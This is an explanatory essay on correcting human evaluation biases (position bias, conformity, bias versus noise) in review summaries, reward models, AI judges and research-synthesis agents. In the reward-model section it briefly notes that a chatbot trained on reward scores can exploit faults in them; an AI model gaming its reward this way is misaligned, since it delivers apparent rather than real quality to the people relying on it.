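# Should AI Aggregators Correct Known Human Biases in the Evaluations They Summarize?

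## What it means to summarize other people's evaluations

An aggregator turns many people's evaluations into one summary, score, ranking or training signal. An evaluation here is any recorded judgment of quality, such as a product review, a star rating, a vote between two answers or the estimate a scientific study reports. Aggregators are older than AI, and include the average star rating and the meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Language models now do much of the aggregating.

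People make systematic errors when they evaluate things. They shift their ratings towards those they have already seen (conformity), judge options differently depending on their order (position bias) and let an overall impression influence their scores for separate traits (the halo effect). An aggregator's developers must decide whether to pass these errors on to the reader or try to correct them.

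### Three aggregators

Amazon uses a language model to write a short paragraph on its product pages about the features and opinions that customers mention most often in their reviews. The company counted nearly 1.5 billion new reviews and ratings in one year, far more than shoppers could read. Apple uses a chain of models in its App Store to break each review into single statements, group them by topic, select some and write a summary.

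AI developers collect evaluations in a different form, the preference label, which records that a person preferred one AI answer to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Developers like this format because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. But the label doesn't show whether the person liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

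A reward model is trained on preference labels to score answers, and engineers use its scores to train an AI system. To build one, they often take an existing language model, replace its final output layer with a component that returns a single number, and adjust the whole model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because it can otherwise exploit faults in the scores. A reward model summarizes evaluations in the sense that it condenses thousands of preference labels into one standard, and an error common to those labels can spread to everything the chatbot writes.

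The remaining case is scientific synthesis. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that take a research question in ordinary language, search for studies, screen them, extract and pool the statistics, and write the report. Members of the public also put such questions to general tools, with uneven results. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical evidence. It uses a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the correctness of the stated facts with coverage of the experts' facts. The best of eight models and research agents scored 0.337 when the Cochrane reviews were blocked. Consumer tools that could look the reviews up scored between 0.361 and 0.522, and often left things out. Some of the error in an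 AI summary therefore comes from the summarizer and would remain even if every evaluator were perfect.

### Collecting, weighting, combining and reporting

Every aggregator collects evaluations, weights them, combines them and reports a result, and somebody has to make a choice at each step.

The first step in summarizing evaluations is collecting them, and this step can change the answer considerably. Amazon bases its AI summaries only on reviews from verified purchases, while Apple first removes spam, profanity and fraud. Taherinezhad and colleagues asked their agents whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by humans, a question on which a human team had already published a meta-analysis. The agents retrieved 28 records and kept eight studies, including five of the human team's seven. They missed one of the other two because it never came up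 in the search, and the other because the system could not readily fetch a PDF. Of the three studies they added, one appeared after the human team's cut-off date, one was on a site the team had not searched, and one was off topic.

The agents' pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the language models, against 0.020 in the human analysis. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider this close agreement because the difference is within the 0.20 tolerance used in earlier work on reanalyses. That seems generous, since a reader of the agents' report would conclude that AI has a small advantage, while a reader of the human report would conclude that it has practically none. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of studies, but this probably doesn't explain all of it, because even the effect sizes that the agents and the humans took from the same studies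 correlated at only 0.69.

An aggregator that weights all ratings equally is still choosing how to weight them. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) imagine a restaurant that receives 2 stars for a year and then 4 stars for a year, and another that receives the same ratings in reverse order. Both average 3 stars, but most diners would rather eat at the one that is improving. For this reason, Amazon gives newer reviews more weight in its star ratings. It also gives more weight to reviews from verified purchases.

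Combining star ratings usually means taking the mean. Votes between pairs need another formula, because a win carries no number of stars. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score for each option. If d is A's score minus B's score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so if A won 75 of 100 votes against B, the fitted lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score changes no prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, the votes therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.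 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The formula also assigns one score to an answer that people may sincerely disagree about. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. The score depends on which comparisons the developers sampled, the model they assumed for the labels, and the loss function they minimized.

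The reporting stage discards most of what is left. An App Store summary is between 100 and 300 characters long. Apple picks topics mainly by popularity, but also considers balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. It gives low priority to matters outside the app, such as food quality in reviews of a delivery service. A fault that only a few users encountered is unlikely to appear in such a short summary, however serious it was for them.

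### Bias and noise

A simple model separates the errors that averaging can remove from those it cannot. Write each rating as a sum:

rating = quality + personal taste + shared bias + noise.

Bias is error that many evaluators make in the same direction, so averaging their evaluations does not remove it. Noise is error that differs from one evaluator to the next, so it shrinks as more evaluations are averaged. Dai and colleagues fitted a more detailed model of bias and noise to 134,730 Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants, with extra terms for harsh reviewers, the influence of earlier ratings and changes in the restaurants. They estimated the standard deviation of the noise at 0.93 stars for reviewers with Yelp's "elite" badge and 0.99 stars for the rest.

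A noise spread of 1 star is therefore realistic. Suppose 100 ratings have that spread and a shared bias of +0.4 stars, leaving taste aside. Independent noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so its spread falls from 1 star to 1/√100, or 0.1. The bias is in every rating, so it remains +0.4 in the average. Ten thousand ratings would cut the noise to 0.01 but leave the bias unchanged.

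In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In the example, this error is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16 for a single rating, mostly from noise, and 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 for the average of 100 ratings, nearly all from bias. Bias and noise contribute equally at about six ratings. Large aggregators use far more ratings than that, so adding more makes the result look more certain but hardly any more accurate.

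The square-root rule assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the noise in an average of 100 ratings would be 0.33 stars instead of 0.1. More ratings could not bring it below 0.32, so correlated noise, much like a shared bias, cannot be fully averaged out.

Differences in taste are harder to classify as errors. Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, and he remarks that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. Averaging partly cancels differences in taste, but the result still reflects the average taste of the people who chose to write reviews. If lovers of spicy food write most of a restaurant's reviews, its rating will be too high for everyone else. That is an error if the rating is meant to guide the general public rather than record what the reviewers thought.

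### When a correction helps

A correction is a deliberate change in the weighting or adjustment of evaluations with the aim of removing a bias. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount c from the average. If the bias is b, an error of b − c remains, and the correction helps only if

|b − c| < |b|.

Squaring both sides gives b² − 2bc + c² < b², which reduces to c² < 2bc. So c must have the same sign as b and be less than twice its size.

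With a bias of +0.4, subtracting any amount between 0 and 0.8 reduces the error. For example, subtracting 0.3 leaves an error of 0.1, but subtracting 0.9 leaves an error of −0.5, which is larger in size than the original bias.

Under this rule, a correction can be the wrong size and still help. Subtracting half the bias, or one and a half times the bias, halves the error. But a correction in the wrong direction always adds error, as does any correction where there is no bias. The rule also has to hold for each product separately. A shop that subtracts 0.3 from all its ratings helps a product with a bias of 0.4, but leaves a product with a bias of 0.1 at −0.2, twice as far off as before. In practice, the bias b has to be estimated. If the estimate is right on average but has a spread of s, subtracting it replaces an expected squared error of b² with one of s², so the correction helps only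 when s is smaller than the bias.

When only the ranking of the options matters, a bias that affects them all equally needs no correction. Dai and colleagues could not tell whether all reviewers were harsh or all restaurants were worse, so they scaled their results to a reviewer of average harshness. Rankings become less accurate when a bias favours some options over others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for this kind of bias in the scores that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each rater's severity separately from each summary's quality. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models, but after the adjustment two models trained on human feedback ranked above it, one of which had been scored by an unusually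 severe rater. This result is suggestive at most, because the researchers could not analyse all the sources jointly and fitted each one separately, which weakens comparisons between them. They call the work a proof of concept.

### Three possible targets

The arithmetic so far assumed that quality is the thing to measure and that somebody knows how far the ratings are from it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can tell how widely the shots scatter, but not how far they are from the bull's-eye. Similarly, noise is visible in the ratings alone, but seeing bias also requires knowing the quantity that a summary should report, which the data do not supply. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the same dataset can support quite different estimands (the statistician's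 word for such quantities), and that the analyst has to choose one before choosing a model.

A summary of reviews might report what the reviewers said, what they would have said without seeing other people's ratings, or how good the product is. Calling the summary biased has no definite meaning until someone chooses which of these it should report. Suppose that a kettle's ratings average 4.4 stars, that the same buyers would have averaged 4.2 if they had not seen one another's ratings, and that the kettle deserves 4.0 based on a test of speed, safety and durability. A report of 4.4 is accurate as an account of what buyers said, but 0.2 too high as an account of their independent opinion and 0.4 too high as a measure of quality. A "corrected" report of 4.0 is accurate as a measure of quality but 0.4 too low as an account of what buyers said.

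The same choice arises elsewhere. Developers can train a reward model to predict the votes people cast, the votes they would have cast if the answers had appeared in a neutral order, or whether the answers are true and useful. A synthesis of studies can describe the published results or estimate the real effect.

The targets can differ widely in practice. *Navigating by the stars*, by Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein, compared average user ratings for 1,272 products with Consumer Reports scores from objective tests. De Langhe said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016) that the higher-rated of two products had only a 57% chance of also doing better in the tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This does not prove the buyers wrong, since they may care about things the testers did not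 score. But buyers also tended to give higher ratings to the more expensive of two products with the same objective qualities. That looks more like a mistake, although some buyers may enjoy owning a premium brand.

Companies do not always distinguish between a product's quality and customers' opinions of it. Amazon introduces its star ratings as a guide to product quality and customer satisfaction, then says its goal is ratings that "honestly reflect what customers think about a product".

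One position, faithful representation, is that an aggregator should report what evaluators expressed, in the proportions in which they expressed it. Apple's stated aim for its App Store summaries, to "accurately reflect the user's voice", fits this position. The other position, correction, is that where evaluators share a known error, the aggregator should estimate and remove it before reporting. Dai and colleagues want to remove observable reviewer biases from restaurant ratings, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish want developers to judge AI models on adjusted scores instead of raw ones.

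## How the order of options changes the verdict

Position bias gives an option an advantage because of where it appears. In a comparison of two answers, it may favor the first or the second. In a list, people are more likely to click the higher results even when those are not the most relevant, as *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains.

The effect of order on votes is the easiest bias to correct. If the order is random, an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so correcting for position loses no information about quality. Most other influences on a vote are less clear-cut. A longer answer, for instance, may win partly because it is more complete.

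### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

One extra number, k, lets the Bradley-Terry model allow for order. When A comes first,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score + k))).

When A comes second, k is subtracted instead of added. A positive k favours the first answer, and a negative k favours the second.

Suppose that the first of two equally good answers wins 55% of the votes. Their scores cancel out, so k, the advantage of coming first, is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. Now take an answer that would win 60% of the votes if order had no effect, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41. If it comes first, its lead rises to 0.61 and it wins about 65% of the votes. If it comes second, its lead falls to 0.20 and it wins about 55%. An answer that always comes first can win even if it is worse. For example, one that would otherwise get 47% of the votes would get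 52%.

Collecting votes in both orders cancels nearly all of this bias. The average of 64.7% and 55.1% is 59.9%, almost exactly the share the answer deserves. Random order works nearly as well and needs no second vote. If a coin toss sets the order for each of 100 votes, an answer might come first 55 times instead of 50. That would raise its share by about half a point, while the ordinary chance error in 100 votes is about 5 points. Randomization turns a shared bias into noise, which averages out over many votes. Supporters of faithful representation have little reason to object, because both methods change only how an aggregator collects votes and leave every vote as cast.

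Averaging the two orders cancels the order effect less exactly when the effect is large. With k = 2, an answer that should win 60% of the time wins 92% of the time when listed first and 17% when listed second. The average is 54%, so the better answer still wins, but by too little. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which combines many AI judgments with a few human ones, therefore estimates a separate order term for each AI judge and ranks the answers by the scores that remain after removing it.

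Estimating the term requires some variety in the order. Suppose a developer always puts its own models' answers first and its rivals' second. Adding 0.2 to the scores of all its own models and subtracting 0.2 from k would leave every prediction unchanged, so no one could tell from the votes whether those models are better or merely benefit from coming first. This is called an identifiability problem. Showing at least one pair in both orders solves it, provided the comparisons link all the options. Cai and colleagues prove that certain loops of comparisons also work. For example, if A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three estimated leads cancels the scores and leaves 3k.

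The order term matters most when nearly all comparisons present the answers in the same order. Cai and colleagues used data from five order-sensitive AI judges in which only 5% of the comparisons had the answers swapped. A standard model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human votes, while the versions with an order term stayed stable.

### How much order affects people

The human evidence mostly points to small order effects, though few studies measured them cleanly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair of AI answers. The second answer came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, while the votes in the rest averaged out to no preference. Excluding the tasks with no preference, the second answer won 53% of the time, an order term of about −0.13. Most of the 5.1-point difference came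 from pairs in which the annotators found one answer only slightly better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the later answer may make a stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In their helpfulness ratings, the annotators favoured the second answer by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. They saw both answers when giving these ratings, so either explanation would predict the gap.

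Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested order more directly. They collected votes on AI answers in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which hides some changes in individual votes, but some of the changes they did find were presumably due to chance rather than order.

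The most even split between first and second answers comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous AI answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study mainly of style, found that the answer in the first position won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes. The margin of error is about 0.3 points, so at face value order had practically no effect. But Zilinskas and colleagues link the even split to the published dataset's balanced construction, so it may partly reflect how the site's staff assembled the data.

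A near-even split between first and second answers can be meaningless as evidence of whether order matters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) report that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. But they had shuffled the answers after people voted, which would hide any order effect in the original votes.

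One study's results are consistent with a larger effect in people. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked annotators to compare AI answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, they preferred answer A to answer B in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. This could be an order effect, or better models may have supplied more of the A answers. The best guess for the effect in careful human annotators still seems to be a few percentage points.

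### AI judges can add an order effect of their own

Developers often ask a language model to compare answers in place of a person. Mikhailov and colleagues gave their pairs to 12 such judges in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. Their verdicts stayed the same after the swap 64.8% of the time. Results varied widely among the judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose whichever answer came first in 45.7% of comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders about 87% of the time. All 12 are older models by the standards of late 2026.

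The direction also varies between judges. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose the second answer 53.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. Two of these preferences are no stronger than that of the human annotators in Wang and colleagues' study. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in AI answers, fitted order terms to eight judges and found that most preferred the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick preferred the first. The order terms in *BayesJudge* (2026) range from near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a strong preference for the second answer for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and it chose the second answer in both orders in 794 of them and the first answer in both orders in only one.

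A developer cannot measure the order effect in one model and subtract it from the verdicts of another. If the second model favors the opposite position, the correction will make the error larger. Swapping the order of the answers avoids this problem because it works whichever position the model favors.

Newer language models are much less sensitive to order. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured the share of verdicts that changed after they swapped the options, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 points for two models from 2024.

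The problem has returned in cheaper systems, though. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were biased by order even though every prompt told them to ignore it, and for one of them the excess reached 24 in 100. These models matter for aggregators that process millions of reviews, because the typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment. If a shop used such a model to decide which of two reviews was more useful, and always put the older review first, its summary could contain a bias that came from the order and not from any reviewer.

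Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the effect but takes twice as many model calls. It changed the decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain is often small because a judge without position bias can still be wrong for other reasons. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found the same with judges that pick a score from a written five-point scale, where the order of the five descriptions affects the choice. Balancing that order detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests and never detectably reduced it, but the gains came from the judges with the strongest bias.

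### When a high place is partly deserved

Ranked lists are harder to correct because the positions aren't assigned at random. Suppose a shop sorts reviews by how many readers have marked them helpful. Good reviews tend to rise, so a high position is some evidence of quality. But readers mostly look at the top of the list, so the reviews there collect more votes whether or not they are the best. The shop favors reviews that got ahead early if it ignores this effect, but if it treats the top reviews' whole lead as bias, it penalizes some that ranked high because they were good.

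The standard remedy is inverse-propensity weighting. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed it for training search engines on clicks. Their basic model splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(the person looks at that place) × P(the person clicks, having looked).

The first factor is the propensity, and it depends only on the place. The second depends on the item. Dividing each click by its propensity makes up for the people who never looked. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a page with these two products:

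| Product | Place | Share of visitors who look | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 100% | 300 | 300 / 1.0 = 300 |
| Y | 5 | 20% | 100 | 100 / 0.2 = 500 |

X has three times as many clicks, but only 30% of the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 50% for Y, so Y has the higher weighted count. The method gives the right answer on average because the expected number of clicks is visitors × propensity × appeal, and dividing by the propensity leaves visitors × appeal.

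Joachims and colleagues prove this under two conditions. Every relevant item must have some chance of being seen, because weighting can't recover clicks on a page nobody opens. The propensities must also depend only on things the system can observe.

The propensities also have to be measured, and ordinary click counts do not reveal them. Y's 100 clicks could mean that 20% of visitors saw the product and half of those liked it, or that half saw it and 20% of those liked it. Joachims and colleagues solve this by bringing back some randomness. For some visitors, the search engine swaps the top result with one further down. If X gets 300 clicks per 1,000 visitors in first place and 60 in fifth, then fifth place gets one fifth as much attention as first place, because the product is the same in both. Comparing rankings requires only these ratios, so nobody needs to know exactly how many people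 look at the first place.

One test used a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped its top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. The estimated chance that a user looked at a result fell, lower down the list, to about 12% of the chance for first place. A ranking system trained on 21 days of clicks, weighted to correct for this difference, then did significantly better with users than the engine's existing hand-tuned system.

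Weighting also makes chance errors larger. At a propensity of 0.12, one click counts as more than eight, so a few accidental clicks can distort the count. In the table, the typical chance error is about 14 for X's weighted count and 47 for Y's. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a system trained on unweighted clicks did better than the weighted system when data was scarce. With more data, the unweighted system hardly improved, because the bias remained. The weighted system approached the quality of one trained on complete human judgments. Setting a minimum propensity, so that no click counts for too much, helped with small datasets.

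In the same simulations, underestimating the position effect in the propensities still gave better results than ignoring it, but overestimating it could do harm. When the propensities are uncertain, it is therefore safer to correct too little than too much, as with subtracting a fixed bias.

Estimates of propensities, the chances that a user looks at each place in a list, are often uncertain. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes an attempt to learn them from a real search engine's logs without swapping any results. The learned propensities did not fall from the top of the list to the bottom, as they should have, possibly because the logs also contained invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and other biases. The researchers switched to fixed weights based on the share of clicks at each place, rising from 1 for the first place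 to 2.51 for the tenth. These weights are more stable, but they don't fully separate attention from quality. If better results tend to rank higher, the top places would get more clicks even from people who looked at everything.

The basic model also assumes that an item's place in the list affects only whether people look at it. Some people click the top result more readily because they trust the search engine, and the weights above do not correct for this. Joachims and colleagues suggest adding this trust to the model by letting the chance of a click after looking depend on place too. Even with perfect propensities, the method estimates what people would have clicked if they had looked at every item, so a poor product with a misleading title might still do well.

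## How earlier ratings change later ones

Most review sites show the current average to people who are about to rate, which encourages conformity, the pull of earlier ratings on new ones. Researchers also call this herding or social influence bias. Shuffling the options works against position bias but doesn't help with conformity, because ratings arrive one at a time and each person sees the earlier ones.

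It is sometimes reasonable to follow other people's ratings. Suppose a diner has a meal she would rate 3 stars at a restaurant that 200 people have given an average of 4.5. Their 200 meals are better evidence about the restaurant than her one, so if her rating is meant to show how good the restaurant is, 4 stars may be her most accurate answer. Economists call this social learning, and a perfectly rational person would do it.

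Either way, the diner's rating is no longer independent of the earlier ones. The aggregator already had the other 200 ratings and needed a report of her meal. Her 4 stars count the earlier ratings a second time and hide much of the new information. Her error also becomes correlated with everyone else's, so averaging removes less of it. Readers would learn more if each diner rated only her own meal and the site combined the ratings.

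### Experiments on early ratings

Products with high early ratings usually get high later ratings, but good products would get both even if early ratings had no influence. To measure that influence, researchers have to change the early ratings themselves. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) describes an experiment that did this on a news site where readers vote on one another's comments. The researchers randomly gave each comment one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average.

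Planted down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but also extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. Taylor, one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. Planted votes also led more people to vote. Taylor and his co-authors found little sign that the extra voters were a different type of person, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. Up-votes led to more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news, so a single correction for the whole site would have been wrong for many comments.

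These final scores were based on very few votes. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports about 308,000 ratings in total, or roughly three per comment. When only three other votes follow a planted vote, the planted vote is a large share of the total.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit. They planted votes at random on posts and comments, checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. Up-votes raised the final scores of posts by 11% and down-votes lowered them by 5%, so Reddit's users did not correct the negative votes. But Reddit ranks posts by score, so a planted vote also changed how many people saw a post, and the 11% increase reflects both conformity and position bias.

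The results for comments are less reliable. Down-votes lowered final scores by 37%, while up-votes had no clear effect on the average. Every comment was supposed to have the same chance of each treatment, but 35,704 received an up-vote and only 28,952 received nothing. Such a gap would almost never occur by chance, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Ratings proved more robust in a test with films that people paid for. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016), in *Culling the Herd*, worked with a telecommunications company that rents films through its customers' televisions. For 24 weeks the company showed a menu of popular films ordered by likes, but randomly moved some films to places they had not earned and displayed false numbers of likes for them. In total, 22,043 customers rented films from this menu, at $1.30 to $5.20 each. Moving a film up one place increased its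 weekly sales by 4%. But promoted films got 33.1% fewer likes than films that belonged in those places, and demoted films got 30.1% more, so the films drifted back to their proper places fairly quickly.

This is weaker evidence against conformity than it may seem. Only premium customers, about 16% of those who could rent films, saw the number of likes. For everyone else, the experiment changed only the order of the films. Even if viewers do conform, an overrated film should get fewer likes than its place suggests, as long as their own opinions also influence their ratings. The experiment shows that the crowd corrected the false rankings, but not how strongly each viewer followed the others.

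Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, studied conformity without planting any ratings. They matched beers across two rating websites and picked out those whose first rating was in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. Who rates a beer first is largely luck, so each beer could serve as its own comparison. Of 12,890 beers with at least five ratings on each site, 254 met this condition. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high. Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the overall average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher on that site.

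The method assumes that luck decided which site gave the high first rating. Lederrey and West checked this by beer style and country. In the large categories, the high first ratings were split almost evenly between the sites, but in some small ones they were not. For example, all five Russian imperial stouts that started high on one site and low on the other got their high first rating on the same site. If that site's users like strong stout more, they would give it high ratings early and late without influencing one another.

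### Why the results differ

Godinho de Matos and colleagues think the customers in their study already knew a lot about the films. Their data support this, since moving a film by one place had an 84% smaller effect on the quarter of films with the most votes on IMDb, a film database, than on the rest. Readers have no such outside knowledge of a stranger's comment, and drinkers have little about an obscure beer.

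The number of earlier ratings also matters. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items and one malicious reviewer, who gave the best item the lowest rating and the worst item the highest. The attack did the most damage when honest reviews were scarce and much less when items already had many. The simulated users don't copy each other's ratings, but most choose what to rate by its displayed average, so an item with an undeserved low score may never get the reviews that would raise it. A method that adjusts only the ratings people gave cannot fix this.

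Users' habits also differ from site to site. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that it would be easier to explain why users of the news site corrected down-votes if they were generally positive. So an aggregator's developers can't borrow an estimate of conformity from another site and have to measure it on their own site.

### How long an early rating lasts

A simple model shows how one early rating can affect an average for a long time:

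rating = (1 − w) × own opinion + w × displayed average.

Here w is the weight that reviewers give to the displayed average. Suppose that everyone's own opinion is 3 stars and w is 0.5, but the first reviewer gives 5. The second reviewer sees a 5 and gives 4. The average is now 4.5, so the third gives 3.75, and the average falls to 4.25. Each new rating shrinks the error in the average by this rule:

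error after n ratings = error after n − 1 ratings × (1 − (1 − w)/n).

When w is 0.5, the average is still about 0.23 stars too high after 100 ratings, and the first rating makes up 11% of the average. If nobody conformed, the average would be 0.02 stars too high and the first rating would make up 1% of it. Reducing the error to 0.02 stars with w at 0.5 would take about 12,700 ratings. When w is 0.8, the average is 0.85 stars too high after 100 ratings.

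The beer data suggest a smaller w. If first ratings follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom 15% are about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 0.5 in the second rating implies a w of about 0.16. With that w, the model predicts a gap below 0.2 by the fifth rating, but the observed gap was about 0.3. Reviewers may have followed the most recent ratings, which both sites also displayed, or the two sites' users may have had different tastes.

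In this model the error shrinks towards zero as long as w is below 1, though it may do so slowly. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version, which still holds after any finite number of fake ratings. The proof assumes that the influence of earlier ratings on a person is unrelated to that person's opinion.

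Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, drop that assumption. They use the same equation, but w can differ from person to person, and they find that

long-run average = true average − (covariance of w and opinion) / (1 − average w).

The covariance is positive if people with high opinions are more easily influenced and negative if people with low opinions are. Suppose half of a product's customers think it deserves 5 stars and ignore the displayed average, while the other half think it deserves 3 and have a w of 0.5. The true average is 4, but the displayed average settles at 4.33, and more ratings won't bring it down. If w also depends on how far a person's opinion is from the displayed average, that average can settle at either of two values when the group is sharply divided. Kontalexi and colleagues simulated the same 10,000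 people rating in different orders and got different final averages.

Some people react against the crowd. A reviewer who thinks a product deserves a 3 but sees an average of 5 may give it a 2 to pull the average down, which corresponds to a w of −0.5. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings?* (2013) describes a model by Omar Besbes and Marco Scarsini in which such reviewers distort the final average only slightly and limit the damage from manipulation. In the model, products usually still rank in the right order even when their averages are off. Kontalexi and colleagues are less optimistic, because the distortion can differ between products, which can reverse their order.

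A site can limit conformity by changing what it displays. Lederrey and West suggest hiding all ratings until a product has ten, so that the first ten are independent. In the example with w at 0.5, this cuts the error after 100 ratings from 0.23 to 0.06. Like showing answers in random order, this changes only how the site collects ratings. The drawback is that the first customers have to choose without any ratings. Lederrey and West had not tested the idea on a live site.

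Giving newer ratings more weight also reduces the error. If the second rating counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the error in the example falls to 0.04, but the result is about 15% noisier than a plain average of independent ratings. Xie and colleagues estimated that suitable weights of this kind would speed up convergence by 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor.

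### Recovering opinions from ratings

If a site knows w and what each reviewer saw, it can turn the equation around:

own opinion = (rating − w × displayed average) / (1 − w).

In the example, the second reviewer saw a 5 and gave a 4. With w at 0.5, the formula gives (4 − 2.5)/0.5, which is 3, the reviewer's true opinion. If the site wrongly assumes that w is 0.8, the formula gives (4 − 4)/0.2, which is 0 and not on the scale. The correction then replaces a rating that was 1 star too high with one that is 3 stars too low.

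Assuming too little conformity is safer than assuming too much. By the rule for when a correction helps, any assumed w between 0 and two thirds brings this rating closer to the reviewer's opinion, and anything above two thirds moves it further away. An assumed w of 0.4 gives an estimate of 3.33. Dividing by 1 − w also magnifies other errors. Rounding to a whole number can shift a rating by half a star, and a w of 0.5 doubles that error to a full star.

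Estimating w is another identifiability problem, because the ratings alone don't determine it. If a 4 follows a 5, the second reviewer may have thought the item deserved a 3 and moved toward the 5, or thought it deserved a 4 and ignored the displayed rating. To estimate w, a site can hide the average from some reviewers at random and compare their ratings with everyone else's, or it can make assumptions about how ratings develop over time.

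### An adjusted average for Yelp

Dai and colleagues used the second approach with their Yelp data. In their model, a reviewer's rating combines her own experience, her stringency (how harshly or generously she usually rates) and an estimate of the restaurant's quality based partly on earlier ratings. The restaurant's actual quality drifts randomly from quarter to quarter.

Conformity and changing quality are easy to confuse because both make a restaurant's successive ratings resemble each other. Dai and colleagues used the ratings' dates to separate them, since quality changes with time while conformity depends on which ratings had already appeared. When they assumed constant quality, reviewers seemed to give earlier ratings a positive weight of less than 25%. When they let quality change, the weight fell to about 1% for elite reviewers and −12% for the others. A negative weight means that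 reviewers exaggerated their differences from earlier reviews. A version in which reviewers look only at the displayed average, as in the model above, gave 7% and −1% for the two groups but fitted the data less well. Either way, conformity on Yelp appears to be far weaker than a w of 0.5.

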